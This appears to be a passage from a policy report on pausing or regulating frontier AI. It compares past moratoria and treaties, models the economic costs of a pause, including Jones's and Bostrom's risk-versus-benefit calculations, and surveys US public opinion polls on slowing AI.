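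The problem grows over time because smaller hidden clusters become dangerous as methods improve. A halt could try to prevent this by banning research, but compliance with a research ban is the hardest thing to inspect. One remedy is to keep the world's supply of chips low, so that progress stays slow even if methods improve. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting chips instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce than the plan's own approach.

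A short halt with the big clusters switched off is therefore probably easier to check than an international licensing system, but a long halt probably isn't. However, governments may let the clusters keep serving customers because idle chips bring in no revenue. Inspectors would then again have to find out what the chips are doing.

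## What earlier moratoria and treaties show

Scientists and governments have halted or restricted dangerous work before, but nobody has yet tried to stop frontier AI development by treaty. The closest precedents for a pause come from biology. The best-tested lasting rules cover weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and some of them failed badly.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

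In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Her instructor phoned Berg to object, and Berg put off the experiment. Within two years, other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA), so one laboratory's restraint no longer achieved much.

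In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They asked researchers only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

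Nobody inspected laboratories to enforce the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists still universally observed it, although many disliked it. It probably helped that the moratorium lasted only seven months and did not restrict most of biology.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had to judge the danger of experiments that nobody had done, and they could get the missing evidence only by doing them. Belrose raises a similar problem for AI, objecting that a pause would leave safety researchers with outdated models. The biologists got around the problem partly by changing the experiments. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, promoted the use of microbes too weak to survive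 outside a laboratory, and one group worked on designing a safer virus for carrying genes. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the meeting voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, though four or five people opposed the final statement. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted that statement as interim rules.

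Full guidelines followed in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they matched each type of experiment with precautions. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on leaving (P4). For some work, researchers also had to use bacteria with only about a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, and Congress never passed a law governing the research. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, as evidence grew that the dangers were slight. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments, and Berg knows of no documented harm to public health.

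The moratorium led to rules, which people loosened as they learned more. But because the feared danger never appeared, the case can't show how well a voluntary halt would contain a real one.

Money soon made cooperation harder. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, researchers racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, and later destroyed them. Herbert Boyer, one of the two scientists in the patent application, found a legal way around the rules. Copying the insulin gene from human cells would have required a P4 laboratory,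 so his company, Genentech, built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines dealt with natural DNA and hardly restricted this work.

Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest now affects so many of them. The people who called for restraint in 1974 were giving up scientific priority, not a product already on sale.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

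Some virologists make viruses more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for such gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses deadlier in mammals or better at spreading through the air. Agency heads could grant exceptions for urgent public health or security reasons. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped would take less than a year.

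The government enforced the pause through its funding, so it did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. Even in government-funded research, the pause was only voluntary for existing grants, although the government did stop work under contract, according to ASPR, an office of the US health department. The pause affected 21 projects, of which 10 later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

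The new policy took 38 months. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a review of each risky project before funding. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* saw problems at once. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, pointed out that researchers had to show that no safer method could answer their question, which they could always do by asking a narrow enough question. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have liked to see the review system working before the pause ended.

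Over the next seven years, the reviewers considered four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. They accepted two with changes and refused to fund the dangerous parts of the others. The process could evidently block funding, but with so few cases it is hard to tell whether risky work was rare or officials seldom referred it for review.

The rules did not last either. A broader policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy came almost 15 months later, in July 2026, and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told scientists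 that any work that might fall under the ban would stay paused until the agency had written its own requirements, which left some American virologists waiting for rules again twelve years after the first pause.

The new policy also covers research based on its potential harm, whereas earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This extends the rule to pathogens nobody thought to list, but it gives officials more to disagree about. The policy mostly exempts work done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that researchers may still use software to design new biological agents, unless a partner of particular concern to the government is involved. A federally funded team could therefore design a virus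 that the policy would forbid it to make.

### Heritable genome editing

Edits to the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos pass to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use such editing to produce children, but they had no power to stop anyone. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Chinese guidelines already forbade this. Several American scientists had heard of his plans but not warned anyone publicly.

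The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the experiment but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019, Eric Lander, then director of the Broad Institute, and colleagues called for a firmer commitment, a global moratorium in which governments would promise to allow no births of gene-edited babies for a fixed period. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that they suggested five years, to give countries time to agree on a framework. Laboratory research and treatments that don't affect descendants would continue.

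Governments never adopted the moratorium, and enforcement came from national law instead. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The prohibition is now under commercial pressure. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing ways to repair genes in embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

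A norm that almost everyone accepted failed to stop one determined scientist. The breach directly affected a handful of children, and governments could tighten the law afterwards. People who fear that a single AI training run could be catastrophic would not expect governments to be able to fix the rules after a breach.

### Weapons treaties with and without inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material actually present and treat eight kilograms of missing plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb. Finke thinks governments accepted this unprecedented intrusion because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, which many governments don't yet believe about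 AI.

At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked sites that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement giving its inspectors access to more places, but countries can decline to sign it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that their samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. But they could not make the country stop its weapons programme, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

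India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Still, only nine countries have them today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation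 in 1992.

Inspections might not have been enough to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, because it allows dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intends. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets.

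The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was far easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories and could visit other sites at short notice. Even one banned missile broke the treaty, so inspectors did not have to decide how many were too many or what they were for.

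The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's missile ban was permanent, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also disliked that the treaty, designed for a rivalry between two powers, did not limit China. The United States left in August 2019, and no treaty replaced the ban.

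### The Montreal Protocol

Governments first agreed to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which mainly committed them to research and set no limits. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans. Later changes ended almost all CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

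Countries had several reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. A fund paid poorer members to change their factories. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and some came to support the ban. A few of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them.

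Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own CFC production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. Foreign scientists could not detect a secret AI training run by sampling the air.

The protocol also has an unusually quick way to tighten its limits. Members can speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who voted against it, without every parliament having to ratify the change. A compute cap would need a similar procedure if it had to fall every year. Governments might refuse to give other countries such power over an industry they value more than aerosol manufacturing.

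### How treaties end

Finke surveyed eight agreements, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one. None sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens if one country wants to leave early.

| Agreement | Intended duration | Notice required to leave | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, ending the treaty |
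| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years; made permanent in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | Nobody; expired in 2009 |
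| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, longer during a war | Nobody |

The arms treaties from 1968 onwards let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, a danger the treaty's negotiators had not had in mind. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

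If an AI treaty had no exit clause, general treaty law would usually prevent a member from leaving, but the member may be able to argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke suggests that one such change could be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

The suggested notice period of four months comes from the same scenario. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to resume before the data centre is finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose the shorter figure. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

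The calculation assumes that members cannot prevent or foresee the outsider's construction. Good chip tracking would give them more warning and allow a longer notice period, while faster construction would require a shorter one. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

A four-month notice period also gives the remaining members time to prepare for a departure. In Gan's main example, a secret project that starts two years into a pause needs 5.7 months to catch the halted leader. The remaining members would have almost ten months before a departing country caught up if it obeyed the rules throughout its notice period, but less than six if it began training on the day it gave notice.

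### Choosing a target and an ending

The two pauses that took effect, on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, both led to rules. The first did so quickly because the scientists who planned the conference and drafted the safeguards also wanted to resume their experiments. The second ended when a policy was adopted, whether or not the policy worked. An AI pause that lasted until governments had set up a regulator would have the same weakness, and companies would have good reason to want the regulator approved early. For genome editing, summit statements took the place of a formal moratorium, and individual countries made the binding rules.

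The more successful treaties restricted things that inspectors could count or measure, such as missiles, plutonium and CFCs. Rules about experiments depended on scientists' honesty and on who paid for the work, and the ban on biological weapons depended on judging a laboratory's purpose. AI chips can be counted, which favours a rule based on computing power. But most of their uses are legal and useful, so inspectors who find the chips must still determine what they are used for, much as they must with a fermenter that could produce either medicines or biological weapons.

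Countries can also see what a countable target leaves unrestricted. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each. The naval powers soon competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size, until another treaty in 1930 limited the cruiser fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. AI developers could likewise train many models just under a treaty's compute threshold, or work on methods the treaty did not count.

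The small number of leading developers makes AI easier to restrain than many earlier technologies. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more readily when they are few and the shared danger is large, and a pause agreed by the United States and China would meet both conditions. Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. Gan's model leaves out this risk, which could be large for AI because the same data centres may serve an army, a bank and a hospital.

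AI's commercial value is a greater obstacle. Refrigerator makers could accept a substitute chemical because they only needed it to provide cooling, whereas AI companies sell the capability a pause would limit. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering might replace some of what a pause would forbid, but probably not enough to make the leading companies support a pause.

AI also changes much faster. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly steady loss of ozone with the exponential growth of AI, and concludes that governments can't begin with research alone, as they did in the Vienna Convention, and add limits later. The gain-of-function pause lasted 38 months before a new policy replaced it. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, a compute threshold set at the start of such a delay would be almost 300 times too high by the end.

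## Economic estimates of what a pause and regulation would cost

AI's commercial value makes governments reluctant to restrain it, but nobody knows how large that value is, because most of it lies in the future. A pause would delay the benefits and could leave expensive equipment idle, while lasting rules would cost companies money to follow. Either could also shift power between companies or countries. Because one side's loss would partly be another's gain, economists can't simply add that loss to the total cost.

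### The price of a year's delay

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. Wachter and Wachter (2026) cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. They read companies' spending as a sign that investors are allowing for a boom that multiplies productivity by about 2.7. Bove (2026) reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a gain of 1.5% over a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% with a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth reaches 30% a year.

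The table shows what a one-year pause would cost under four of these forecasts if the gains arrive steadily and the pause delays all of them.

| Forecast | Gain from AI | Annual output lost through a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% over ten years | 0.07% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% over ten years | 0.15% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% over ten years | 0.7% |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year instead of 2% | About 21% |

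Goldman Sachs's figure amounts to almost $700 billion a year worldwide. The three lower figures probably overstate what a pause would cost if the forecasts are right, because businesses could keep adopting existing models. But the forecasts may be too low. According to the Richmond Fed, Acemoglu based his 2024 forecast on the tasks that models were meant to perform at the time. Models can now do far more. Because of these forgone benefits, Finke notes, most proposals to limit AI include plans for ending the limits.

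### Idle chips and falling share prices

A halt could also strand investment. West (2026) told a Senate committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports more than 3,000 American data centres planned or under construction.

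How much of the investment in AI equipment a halt would waste depends on which uses stay legal. If $700 billion of equipment lasts five years, switching it all off for one year wastes about $140 billion. If only a fifth of it sits idle while the rest serves customers, the waste is about $28 billion. Switching off the big clusters is the easiest kind of halt to verify, but it also wastes the most money.

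The most direct estimate of a pause's cost comes from an investor who was worried about his own AI shares. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) models a two-year pause starting in 2028, in which an international agency's restrictions slow AI progress to a fifth of its normal pace and cut spending on training by 90%. It forecasts revenues and interest rates with and without the pause, then estimates how far share prices would fall. In the model, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 27.8% at once, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% after a year. Frontier labs lose 69% of their value and chipmakers 56%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost completely within a year.

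The initial fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%, depending on the assumptions made about AI's importance to growth and how much of its value needs new training runs. All of these figures are based on the assumption that economic growth would otherwise rise to 30% a year by 2040, so they belong with the most optimistic forecast in the table above. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for one year and 29.6% for four. One reason is that, in the model, regulation also halves the pace of progress after the pause, so the estimates combine the cost of the pause with that of the lasting rules that follow.

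On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that the estimate equates the stock market with the economy, and that money leaving AI would move into the next-best investment. Another argued that only mass replacement of workers could justify AI companies' valuations. If so, part of shareholders' losses in a pause would be wages that workers kept.

Gan measures a different loss, the value of the services that a lab's customers would go without. In one version of the companion model, a lab spends a year on safety research, then develops AI on the usual schedule while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of five years of service, because AI improves so fast that most of the value comes late. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research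 is as productive as Gan's main example assumes, customers lose 4.1% in the version with the smallest loss.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean lost benefits and other drawbacks, but they do not quantify them. One drawback is that a government could abuse its powers to monitor data centres and researchers, though they think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices.

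### Growth against survival

Economists have tried to work out how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth

Here risk is the yearly chance of extinction, and the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. Suppose the AI produces 10% growth a year. If the risk is 1% a year, risk times the multiple is 6%, which is less than growth, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the product is 12%, which is more than growth, so society should stop at once. Jones invented both risks for illustration, but the example shows that the answer is very sensitive to a number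 nobody can measure.

As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly. With a risk of 1%, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, and the multiple is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is

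1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%

If γ is 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. Society then stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk.

In a second model, Jones looks for the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to get such an AI.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
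| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, no amount of wealth alone would justify the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues have in mind, but wealth combined with much longer lives would. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, whereas a longer life directly offsets a risk of death. The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends more on medical advances than on economic growth.

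Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would think the first much worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that option, and a 2025 correction to its code revealed cases where a pause was worthwhile.

### Bostrom's argument for people now alive

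The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the medical case for speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once lengthens the average life when

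(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. By the same arithmetic, a government could justify killing 96% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

A pause only postpones the launch, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Each year of waiting makes AI safer, but some people die who might have been saved. If safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate k, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

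p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the later one, 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and p is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches this level in about eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
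| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research makes slow but real progress. Waiting usually gains too little if there is almost no progress, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast. In Gan's race model, safety progress is about 64% a year and the starting risk is 75%. With those values, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years, far longer than the two rivals in Gan's main example would keep to a pause.

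The best delay also depends heavily on other assumptions. A 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies no delay in the table, but it justifies a 29-year delay if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops back to zero. Better medicine without superintelligence would favour waiting. In one scenario, it lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

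Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military.

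Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people also care about their children's lives and humanity's survival, not only their own healthy years. One argued that the paper's moral assumption settles its answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations.

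### Counting future generations

A delay of some years would matter little to people not yet born, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to help them if the risk from AI is high compared with all other extinction risks. Otherwise, delay tends to hurt them, because it postpones the protection that a safe superintelligence could provide against engineered pandemics and other dangers.

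Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end them. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's calculation. If the other dangers carry a 1% yearly risk, the best wait is about eight years. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about how long a pause should last.

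Jones finds that concern for the future can also justify taking risks. With γ at 2, an AI that brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate is worth a 30% risk of extinction. Giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But the model assumes that society must adopt the AI now or never. If a pause only delays this gain in lifespan, future generations lose very little.

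### What it costs to follow the rules

Lasting rules would cost far less than a pause, at least as governments have written them so far. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that making a €170,000 high-risk system comply would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and checking it another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that it would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose research for the Commission was the basis for the estimate, replied that such costs would apply only to high-risk systems, a small share of the total, and mainly to companies that did not already take the required precautions.

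Even €31 billion is about a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. But these estimates mostly concern the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so nobody can yet check them against actual costs. They are also of little use for estimating the cost of an international licensing system, which would need inspectors and could refuse permission to train a model.

The Commission claimed in November 2025 that its digital package, which included the amendment to the AI Act, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total also covers changes to rules on data and cybersecurity, so the amendment accounts for only part of it. Some of the savings come from delaying protections, and the total does not include the value of those protections.

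### Do restrictions protect the leaders?

Compliance costs fall most heavily on small companies. The Center for Data Innovation calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to bring a single high-risk system to market, a sum that would be negligible for Google or OpenAI. Critics therefore suspect large AI companies of inviting regulation to keep out competitors.

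Anthropic faced a similar suspicion in June 2026, when it called for the option of a coordinated pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Sceptics saw the call as a way to draw regulators to the frontier of AI while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about the criticism.

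The best reply to the claim that leading labs would gain from a pause is that a real one would hurt them most. Frontier labs lose a larger share of their value than any other group in Bayesian Investor's model, and rivals could use the time to catch up. The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause is a reason to doubt its motives, but it is weak evidence about who would gain.

Whether a pause or regulation favors today's leading AI companies over newcomers depends on its terms. The draft treaty would let companies keep selling models trained above its limit but forbid newcomers to train their own, which would protect today's leaders while it was in force. Plan A would help newcomers by making frontier companies publish their research. A licensing law could exempt small firms, as California's revenue test partly does, but the exemption would also cover a small firm that built something dangerous.

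Governments might gain more power than companies. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, worries that Anthropic's warnings encourage the US government to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China. The group compares this with the government's decades of effort to keep strong encryption from civilians.

### Countries with no frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier lab to shut down, but a halt would still delay any gains AI might bring to their incomes and health. Jones's model suggests that poorer people should accept more risk for these benefits. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, compared with 6 times for the average American. For growth of 10% a year, that person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while the average American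 should accept up to 1.7%. Bostrom similarly argues that the poor, the old and the sick have the most to gain from faster AI development. These results assume that the benefits reach them, which is far from certain if a few foreign companies own the technology.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow, partly because of the two powers' influence. They suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions where rewards fail. Members would still have to monitor even a university's small cluster of AI chips.

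Countries can also lose economically from rules that others write, even without a halt. In June 2026, an American order cut off customers abroad from Anthropic's newest models, and those customers had no say in it. Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, a country without an approved regulator could lose export markets for goods that rely on AI, even if it had never trained a large model. Open-weight models offer some protection because no foreign government can switch them off, but Plan A would ban the advanced ones. A fairer bargain could be modeled on the fund that helped poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, with the countries that most want a halt paying some of the others' costs.

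## What the public and AI experts say they want

A government that pauses AI development or regulates it strictly needs voters to tolerate the drawbacks. Most polls on AI come from the United States, and groups that want tighter rules paid for several of them. Nearly all the polls show a majority in favor of more caution, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the question asked, and a person can want slower development without wanting a halt.

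### From "too fast" to "ban"

The mildest poll questions are only about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). People can hold this view and still dislike every proposal for slowing AI down.

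Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two American polls from 2023. In one, 49% said AI development was too fast, while 30% chose the option that its pace was fine. In the other, by the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI regulation, 72% preferred slowing down and 8% preferred speeding up. When the institute added detail to the question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, but support for speeding up rose to 15%.

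Support for a pause has usually been a little lower. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause like the one in the open letter. About 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. YouGov had just found 58% to 61% support using several other wordings, and Rethink Priorities suspected its more neutral wording explained the difference.

By the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. But the question attributed the idea to "some experts" and described the pause as lasting until stronger regulations were in place, which gave people who mainly wanted the regulations good reason to say yes.

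The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 about superhuman AI, its term for superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

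On advanced AI more generally, 64% of respondents to the same poll supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both, and at least 37% did, since the two figures add up to 137%. These people apparently did not see a pause and regulation as competing policies.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, shows that respondents first read a description that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But they also read that many researchers believed AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, which may have made some of them more cautious.

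In a later poll, conducted in February 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed that developing superintelligence should be illegal until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it was safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). Only 9% disagreed, but 24% were unsure, compared with 14% who were unsure about requiring that operators be able to shut powerful AI down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in September, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

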